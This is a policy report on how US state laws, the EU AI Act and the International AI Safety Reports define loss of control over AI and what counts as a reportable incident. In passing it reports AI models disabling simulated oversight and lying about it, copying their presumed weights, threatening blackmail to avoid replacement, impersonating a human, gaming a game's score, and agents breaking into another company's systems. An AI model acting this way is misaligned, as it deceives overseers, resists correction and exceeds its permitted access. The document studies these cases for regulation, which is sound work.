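# How laws and official reports define loss of control over AI

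## What does a legal definition of loss of control have to settle?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase entered law in 2025, first in a California statute on the most powerful AI models and then in New York and Illinois laws modelled on it. It also appears in a European Union code of practice and in the International AI Safety Reports, which scientists write for governments. The phrase has different meanings in these texts, and the wording determines which events a company must report to the state, what safeguards engineers must build into a product, and which dangers a developer must study before releasing a model.

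In the United States, the wording of a legal definition can determine whether an AI company has to disclose a loss of control, because few other laws would require it to. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws cover particular cases. Public companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all fifty states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. If an AI system escapes its restrictions without leaking personal data or causing an incident material to investors, a state law on frontier AI may be the only law that could require a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*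 that California's law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Models, agents and developers

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs (a question, a picture, a page of code) into useful outputs. Frontier models are the largest and most capable of these. They are general-purpose, so a single one may write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions.

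An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. A person may approve every step or see only the finished work. California's law regulates the model and does not define an agent. This makes the law hard to apply, because one model can run as thousands of agents at once. If one agent gets out of its closed test environment, the developer has lost control of that agent but can probably still shut down the others. It is unclear whether that counts as losing control of the model. European law distinguishes the general-purpose model from the AI system, which is roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable, and sets different duties for each.

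The state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computation. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the California act, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later training on top of it. A company qualifies once it starts such a run. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents to the state, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so, of up to $1 million per violation.

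### The texts and their legal force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and already binds frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025, and the amended version dates from 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three acts similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since the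 big developers operate in all three states.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is binding in every member state, and its duties take effect in stages. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. These developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the systemic-risk requirements.

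The International AI Safety Reports, published in January 2025 and February 2026, review the scientific evidence for governments and are not legally binding. They still matter to lawyers because a regulator who needs a definition is likely to look for one that many experts have already accepted.

### Three legal uses

One way lawmakers have used loss of control is as a reporting trigger, a condition that obliges a company to notify the authorities. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. In both states the company makes the first judgment about its own product, often on incomplete facts, so if the trigger is vague, a careful company may not know when to report and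 a reluctant one can avoid reporting. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) of how to implement California's SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, which would mean that the trigger determines what evidence the state will have.

Under the EU's human-oversight rule, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design it so that people can monitor, override and stop it. A company can breach this duty by leaving out a stop function, even if nothing goes wrong.

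Laws also treat loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and it lists a model evading control as one way a catastrophe could happen. The EU's rules for general-purpose models work in a similar way. A wide definition does fairly little harm here, because including an unlikely scenario only adds some analysis. The same wording in a reporting trigger could produce more reports than the office receiving them can read.

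California may add a use with higher stakes, in which the definition could decide whether a company may keep its product running. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if the company refuses to contain it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One of the two grounds for an order would be compelling evidence of "a serious risk of loss of human control", according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

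### Five questions

There is no agreed definition for a legislature to copy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they diverged too much to yield a common one. They then looked at older safety-critical industries and found that the phrase was no more settled there. In the car industry it can mean that a vehicle rotates away from the path its driver intended. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information, and in the nuclear sector anything from a runaway chain reaction to a misplaced radioactive source. Read alongside the statutes, the disagreements they found come down to five questions, and a company or a court will have to answer any that the drafter leaves open.

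A legal definition of loss of control has to settle whose control matters. A developer controls a model by training it, restricting it and being able to withdraw it, while a user controls it by giving instructions that it follows. If thieves copy a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the developer has lost control and the thieves have gained it. This theft counts as loss of control if the definition is based on the developer's control, but not if the model must be beyond everybody's control. The experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety chose the stricter definition, with systems operating "outside of anyone's control". A user can also lose control while the developer keeps it, as when an agent ignores its user and deletes her files but the developer could cut it off at any moment. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading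 the control of either its developer or its user, but its requirement to report loss of control mentions neither.

A legal definition has to settle whether control means the ability to steer a system or actually watching and steering it. Suppose a company leaves its agents working overnight with nobody watching, and the stop button works. The company has control all night in the first sense, but loses it in the second when the staff go home. Both meanings are in use, and Stix and colleagues found some definitions based on control and others based on oversight. In aviation, "loss of control" can cover a remote pilot who is unable to command a drone, which is a test of ability. SB 53 leans towards actual supervision in one place, where its catastrophic risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Ability is probably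 closer to what most people mean by control, but it is hard to prove, since a stop button that nobody has pressed may not work.

A legal definition also has to settle which events count as loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines the term broadly. Its definition lists seven alternatives, the first of which is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, that includes a customer-service bot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. By contrast, the Gladstone Action Plan of 2024 reserved the term for an AI that "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Most of the difficult cases lie between these, such as an agent that leaves its test environment or one that tries to disable its monitoring and fails. The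 failed attempt is especially hard to classify because the system worked against human control but did not escape it. Some definitions also cover only systems more intelligent than humans, which would exclude a weaker system that did the same damage.

A legal definition also has to settle how long the loss must last. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, described systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues read the first International AI Safety Report in the same way. They read the EU's Code of Practice as not necessarily requiring the loss to be irreversible. Permanence is an odd condition for a reporting trigger because nobody can observe it in the first days. A company would have to forecast it, and would have nothing to report if it recovered control on the third day. Counting every brief lapse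 also has a drawback. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where alarms over minor events lead people to dismiss the larger threat as speculative.

Finally, a definition must settle whether a loss of control has to cause harm to count. SB 53 sets a harm threshold, making a loss of control reportable in its own right only when it causes death or bodily injury. Investigators can verify an injury far more easily than a loss of control, and companies don't have to report every oddity in testing. But the report comes only after someone is hurt, and an event that hurt nobody need not be reported as a loss of control, even if it plainly pointed to something worse. Other definitions require only a risk of harm. In a RAND report on emergency preparedness, for example, the consequences need only be "potentially catastrophic".

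A drafter can answer any of the five questions with a bright-line rule or a standard. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a bright-line rule because it fixes in advance what counts as speeding. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard, which leaves the judgment to the driver, the police officer and ultimately the court. In SB 53, the 10^26 threshold is a bright-line rule, while "loss of control", which the statute never defines, operates as a standard.

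This report groups the three state laws together because they share a template, and treats the EU's two sets of rules separately because they apply to different things. That gives four bodies of text and twenty answers to find.

| | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU AI Act: human oversight | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | International AI Safety Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
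| Whose control? | | | | |
| Ability or exercise? | | | | |
| What event counts? | | | | |
| How lasting? | | | | |
| Is harm required? | | | | |

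## How do the International AI Safety Reports define loss of control?

Unlike SB 53, the International AI Safety Reports define loss of control. Their definition changed between the first full edition, in January 2025, and the second, in February 2026. Under the newer definition, a reversible loss of control may still count if reversing it is costly enough.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs the reports, which began with an interim edition in May 2024. A hundred AI experts wrote the first full edition, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. More than 100 worked on the second, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid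 Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for governments to discuss it at the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. The reports' definition of loss of control is fairly general, probably because it has to suit many authors who disagree deeply about the danger.

### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI ends up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one in which the systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

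The 2025 and 2026 definitions differ when people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto servers in forty countries, and engineers work out that they can remove it if every affected cloud company shuts down for a week and rebuilds its machines. On a strict reading of the 2025 wording, this is not a loss of control, because there is a clear path to regaining it. On the 2026 wording it is, because that path is extremely costly, and it would still count as one if the companies took that path and succeeded.

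The new wording may also exclude a few cases that the old one covered, because whether there is a clear path depends on what people know at the time. Suppose nobody can see how to stop an agent on Monday, but an engineer finds an inexpensive fix on Thursday. There was no clear path to regaining control on Monday, yet regaining it was never extremely costly. The change may have been intended only as a clarification, since a path that would ruin a country is hardly a clear one. But the two wordings would produce different results in a statute.

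*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to such events, adopts the 2026 definition and sorts incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This division is simpler than the severity scales other researchers have proposed. It separates cases in which a government can still plan and pay for a recovery from cases in which the new situation is permanent.

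### The five questions

Both editions refer to "anyone's" control, so the theft of a model is not a loss of control in their sense, though it could become one if the thief then gave up control. The 2025 edition describes how one person with a sufficiently capable system might do this by instructing it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including their own. Some people might want to give up control, and the same edition quotes a founding figure of machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

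The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. The 2026 wording also suggests that control is an ability, since it depends on whether people can regain control. Under both editions, a company that leaves its agents working unwatched overnight therefore keeps control, provided it can still stop them.

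Few events meet either definition, because both describe a scenario, meaning a lasting state of affairs, and cover only general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition separates these scenarios from present-day cases where AI systems behave in ways their developers or users did not intend, which it discusses in a chapter on reliability. An agent that tries to disable its monitoring and fails has shown a capability relevant to loss of control, but nobody has lost control of it.

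Neither wording sets a minimum duration. Both depend on how hard it would be to regain control, so an agent that its developer can shut off within an hour at little expense does not qualify.

Neither definition mentions harm. The 2025 edition states that the consequences of losing control need not be catastrophic, and compares the case to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) made the same point. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* nevertheless adopts the 2026 definition on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic or existential risks. That reading has some support, as the 2026 chapter concentrates on "particularly severe" scenarios. But the definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, not on how much damage the system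 does in the meantime, so a harmless program that nobody could ever delete would meet it.

### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. In a passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to the system and stop checking them, without the system resisting oversight. According to the 2025 edition, this can happen because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or because people trust the system so much that they don't try. Psychologists have documented many cases of people trusting older automated systems too much, a tendency called automation bias. Competition also discourages oversight, since a company or government that checks every decision may fall behind one that doesn't.

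Passive loss of control is hard to reconcile with the idea that control is an ability. Managers who could overrule a system but never do still have control as the 2025 edition defines it. They lose it only when they can no longer take the decisions back, perhaps because nobody remembers how to make them. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system balance its grid for ten years, until no employee can do the job by hand and switching the system off would black out a region. Training new staff is a clear path to regaining control, but it would be slow and extremely expensive, so the 2026 wording fits this case better than the 2025 wording.

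A footnote in the 2026 edition limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and refers readers to a separate chapter on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also concentrated on active loss and noted that researchers had studied passive loss very little. As a result, nearly all the evidence in the reports concerns systems that work against human control.

### What would have to be true first

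The 2026 edition names three conditions for an active loss of control. A system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The 2025 edition named only the capabilities and their use as main factors, but noted that the capabilities needed would depend on the system's deployment setting and safeguards.

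Both editions list capabilities that researchers consider relevant to loss of control. Both lists include autonomous planning and action, deception, persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (including detecting that a conversation is a test), and the ability of a system to make and maintain copies of itself. The 2025 list adds scheming (achieving goals by evading oversight), offensive cyber capabilities, AI development, and general research. The 2026 list, described as a selection, replaces scheming with "oversight evasion" and omits the other three. Elsewhere, the 2026 chapter mentions offensive cyber capabilities as a way for a system to prevent people from regaining control. Experts disagree on which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control. The lists describe only what systems do, with no assumption that they are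 conscious.

The 2026 edition reports laboratory evidence for several capabilities relevant to loss of control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied files to a new server after researchers had presented them as its own code and weights. But models could not reliably complete other steps that self-replication would require, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concludes that the capabilities existed in rudimentary form, and that when models showed them, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

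### How likely the experts think it is

Neither edition gives a probability. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome could be so severe. They agreed that the systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The 2025 edition does not rule out dangerous capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but describes them as unlikely in that period otherwise.

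A year later, opinions still varied widely. The 2026 edition attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Those who find the worst outcomes implausible argue either that AI systems will never become capable enough to cause them or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible.

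The disagreement about behaviour is the hardest to settle with current evidence. One argument for worry is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. A system whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. Some mathematical models support this, but the 2025 edition explains that some of the main ones falsely assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. They also rely on a notion of an AI system's "goals" that researchers cannot yet observe directly. There is better evidence that systems can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, so the AI learned to go to that place, and when the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it. That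 was a narrow system, and the 2025 edition found little evidence that this kind of error was a major problem in general-purpose ones.

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the 2026 edition had also judged that agents could not yet operate on their own long enough for a loss of control to occur. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 and Bengio co-chairs, published an assessment of the breach in September 2026. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three conditions in the 2026 edition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but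 it didn't take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

### Other scientific wordings

The UN panel also sets a much lower threshold. Under its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The loss need not be permanent or difficult to reverse, and the definition covers a system that people can stop only some of the time. This is closer to the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, than to the report that Bengio chaired seven months earlier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering to AI, presents the EU definition alongside the 2025 report's. Unlike the report's definition, the EU's has no condition about regaining control.

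The Singapore Consensus has kept the older test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used the same words but gave an example of such a system, which the 2026 version drops: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and a Chinese government-linked telecommunications academy, so the older test has support among Chinese as well as Western scientists.

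The Singapore text covers more than the International AI Safety Report's 2026 chapter. It includes passive as well as active loss of control, and the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents. Casper and Mindermann cite existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and report credible fears that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species online. They also include gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single moment of escape. But they judge that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Testing for abilities such as replication or resistance to shutdown can make the predictions more concrete, but it doesn't show that a system could combine them.

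### What a statute would need to add

A reporting deadline has to run from some moment, which a definition of a scenario doesn't need to specify. If California and New York used the 2025 wording, their deadlines could not start until a company had grounds to think there was no clear path to regaining control. Under the 2026 wording, the company would need an estimate of what regaining control would cost.

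The word "anyone's" is also a problem for a law that places duties on particular companies. A developer can find out whether it still controls its own model, but usually not whether a thief, a cloud provider or a foreign government could stop a copy that is running elsewhere. A statute would have to specify whose control matters, most likely the developer's.

A law that used the phrase "extremely costly" would need to set an amount and specify whose costs count. A legislature could borrow the $1 billion figure from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it would still have to decide whether to include the revenue that customers lose while engineers have a system switched off. If it did, a precautionary shutdown of a popular model might cause a minor fault to count as a loss of control, and companies would have a reason to delay the shutdown.

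The scientific definitions leave out the events a regulator would most want to hear about. In the 2026 edition, a model that disables its monitor, or copies its weights to another server before engineers catch it, is only a warning sign. If a state used the edition's definition as a reporting trigger, it would receive no report until control was already extremely costly or impossible to regain, when a report would be least useful. The definition works much better for risk assessment, where a developer has to study how a scenario might arise. Casper and Mindermann list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for AI systems' control-undermining capabilities and propensities as a research priority, so the scientists do not yet have a ready-made test to offer a legislature.

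## What counts as a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois?

Harm, which plays no part in the International AI Safety Reports' definition of loss of control, is the main test in California's SB 53. The act requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these four kinds of event is one:

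- unauthorised access to, modification of or copying-out of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

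Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's list almost word for word.

### Access to the weights

A developer must report an incident if a model's weights were accessed, modified or copied out without authorisation and a person died or suffered bodily injury as a result. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. The wording does not require a human to have done this, so it could cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server.

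The injury will usually be much harder to establish than the intrusion. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and the developer notices within a day. The developer has no incident to report under SB 53, although the thieves can now run the model and strip out its safeguards. If the group uses the model in September to help make a poison, and someone falls ill, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. But the developer may never find out, because someone would have to trace the poison to the group and then the group's methods to the stolen model. Developers could therefore file very few reports under this trigger even if thefts were common.

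### Harm from a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

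- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

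The incident definition refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without repeating the casualty and damage thresholds. The natural reading is that the catastrophe must have happened, with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) seem to read it that way in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, where they describe the condition as "materialized catastrophic harm". A looser reading would include smaller losses from an event that could have reached that scale. If a model attacked hospital computers without supervision and caused $200 million in damage, the developer would have to report it under the looser reading, but probably not under the natural one.

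A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable" under the act, so a developer could also argue that a disaster nobody anticipated doesn't qualify. I doubt a court would accept this after a large loss of life, especially as the act requires a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes.

### What "evading the control" adds

SB 53 comes closest to describing loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." This makes some losses of control reportable even if they injure nobody. For example, an agent running a chemical plant might ignore its operators' orders to stop and cause an explosion that destroys $2 billion of property while the site is empty. The loss-of-control trigger would not apply, because nobody was hurt. Nor would the agent have carried out a cyberattack or committed anything like murder or theft.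 But it would have evaded its user's control, so the developer would have to report the explosion as harm from a catastrophic risk.

The phrase is narrower than "loss of control" in one respect. "Evading" suggests that the model did something to escape, so the phrase probably excludes passive losses of control, such as the electricity company whose staff can no longer run the grid by hand. "Loss of control" is broad enough to include that case, at least if someone is injured.

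Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks before any harm occurs, and their published frameworks must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries might alert officials to a problem that no incident report would mention, but the act does not require them to list individual events.

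### Loss of control that injures someone

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "control" or "loss of control". The phrase "loss of control" appears three times, each time without explanation. The legislature's opening findings list it with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a possible catastrophic risk. It also appears in the definition of a critical safety incident and in a parallel definition that applies to whistleblowers.

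A developer therefore has to decide whether there was a loss of control, and then whether it caused a death or bodily injury. Suppose a warehouse robot that runs on a frontier model breaks a worker's wrist. If a supervisor had pressed the stop button and the robot carried on, the case for loss of control is strong. If the robot misjudged a distance while following instructions, this looks like an ordinary industrial accident. If the stop button worked but nobody was near enough to press it, the answer depends on whether control means being able to stop the robot or actually supervising it, which the act does not settle.

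California's loss-of-control trigger also has no minimum duration. A lapse of a few seconds could qualify if it hurt somebody, though it would fall far short of the International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition. California's wording is therefore much wider than the report's on duration, but its harm condition makes it narrower overall for most practical purposes.

A court might consult the legislature's records for the meaning of loss of control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes loss of control scenarios as ones where models operate harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". The committee attributed this description to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but that report's definition is far stricter.

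The committee's examples also suggest a broad idea of the problem. In one, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and crash because this scored more points than finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 tried during a test to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. Presumably the researchers could have ended either experiment at any time. A committee analysis doesn't bind a court, but it is some evidence that the legislators who approved the bill were not thinking only of irreversible escapes.

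The missing definition has probably mattered less than one might expect so far, because the loss-of-control trigger applies only after an injury. If the legislature removed the injury condition and changed nothing else, the events companies had to report under that trigger would depend entirely on the undefined phrase.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception trigger has the most conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

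The deception must target the developer, so misleading a user or an outside company is not enough. An agent that falsified a log to hide its network traffic from the developer's monitoring software would meet this condition. An agent that left its test environment through a network connection engineers had forgotten to close may well be more dangerous, but it might not meet the condition, since it could leave without deceiving anybody.

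AI companies try to provoke deception in order to study it, which is presumably why the act has an exception for evaluations. The committee's September analysis describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model then indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. If companies had to report results like these, they might run fewer such experiments. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", so it does not seem to apply if a company is testing a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly tricks the monitoring software.

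The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to apply. A developer has to judge whether the deception shows that a disaster on the act's scale has become more likely, but the act sets no baseline for the comparison and no threshold for what is material. A false log entry could be a trivial fault, or it could show that the monitoring behind the company's whole safety case doesn't work. A developer that quickly fixed the fault and an outside expert could disagree in good faith about whether the risk had materially increased. If the company decides that it had not, officials may never hear of the event.

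### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. The agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal that also accepts reports from the public. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

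If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. This duty applies only if the incident already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that loses control of a model on Monday and expects it to injure people on Tuesday does not necessarily have a critical safety incident on Monday, so it may not have to warn anyone under this act.

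As an example of the emergency rule, the committee's September analysis describes a developer that detects its model helped to develop a bioweapon. The final wording doesn't seem to cover this case, because none of the four triggers clearly applies until the weapon has harmed somebody. The legislature may not have noticed that narrowing the definition of an incident would also narrow the emergency rule.

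Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report, and only large developers face penalties. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers could then follow instead.

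Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying companies. If a summary contains no incidents, readers cannot tell whether nothing went wrong or whether any problems fell below the harm threshold.

Employees can sometimes disclose information that their company does not have to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but nobody needs to have been hurt. The whistleblower chapter also defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly,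 covering models below the computation threshold and theft of model weights that damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not extend the company's duty to report.

### From SB 1047 to the September amendments

Three of the four triggers used to be easier to meet. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, even if nobody had been harmed. The listed events included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of the controls on a model.

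Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objects that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could create a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He does not criticise early incident reporting in those passages. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

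He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended that developers report adverse events to the government. It noted that similar systems in other industries collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the group's recommendations, and the July 2025 draft was still fairly close to them. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on 16 July, describes that draft and the changes the committee wanted.

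| Event | July 2025 draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries (the committee proposed 50), or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
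| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching a danger threshold set by its developer | Added by the committee, for the first time a model reaches it | Not included |

Removing property damage from the loss-of-control trigger may be the most important of these changes. The committee's July amendments defined property to include intangible property, which would plausibly cover data. Under that wording, a developer would probably have had to report an agent that escaped its control and corrupted another company's files. Under the final wording, the developer has to report such an incident only if somebody is injured, the damage exceeds $1 billion, or the agent's deception of the developer meets the separate test.

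Unlike the others, the danger-threshold trigger would have relied on capability thresholds that AI companies already set for their own models, such as the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The committee wanted companies to tell the attorney general, who would have received all the reports under the July draft, when a model first crossed one of these thresholds. The state would then have heard about a dangerous capability before anyone had used it.

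Industry groups objected to much of the July draft. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called evasion of human control a highly abstract risk. It argued that companies might face investigation for what a model could enable rather than for "what it has demonstrably done". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigations. It also pointed out that a developer may have no way of knowing about an incident if another company has modified its model and is running it.

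The legislature amended the bill on 5 September 2025. The committee's analysis six days later lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They included limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The analysis gives no other reason for the harm condition.

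Some amendments closely match the coalition's objections. The coalition had complained that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack", and the final definition of catastrophic risk covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The coalition had also said that referring to both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory, and the final definition keeps only the first.

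The harm condition meets the Chamber of Progress's point, because companies now report mostly what has happened and not what might happen. It does less to answer the complaint about vagueness. The legislature made "loss of control" matter less often, but the phrase is no clearer than it was in July, and the deception trigger gained a new and rather vague test. In September the coalition still argued that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days, and it asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

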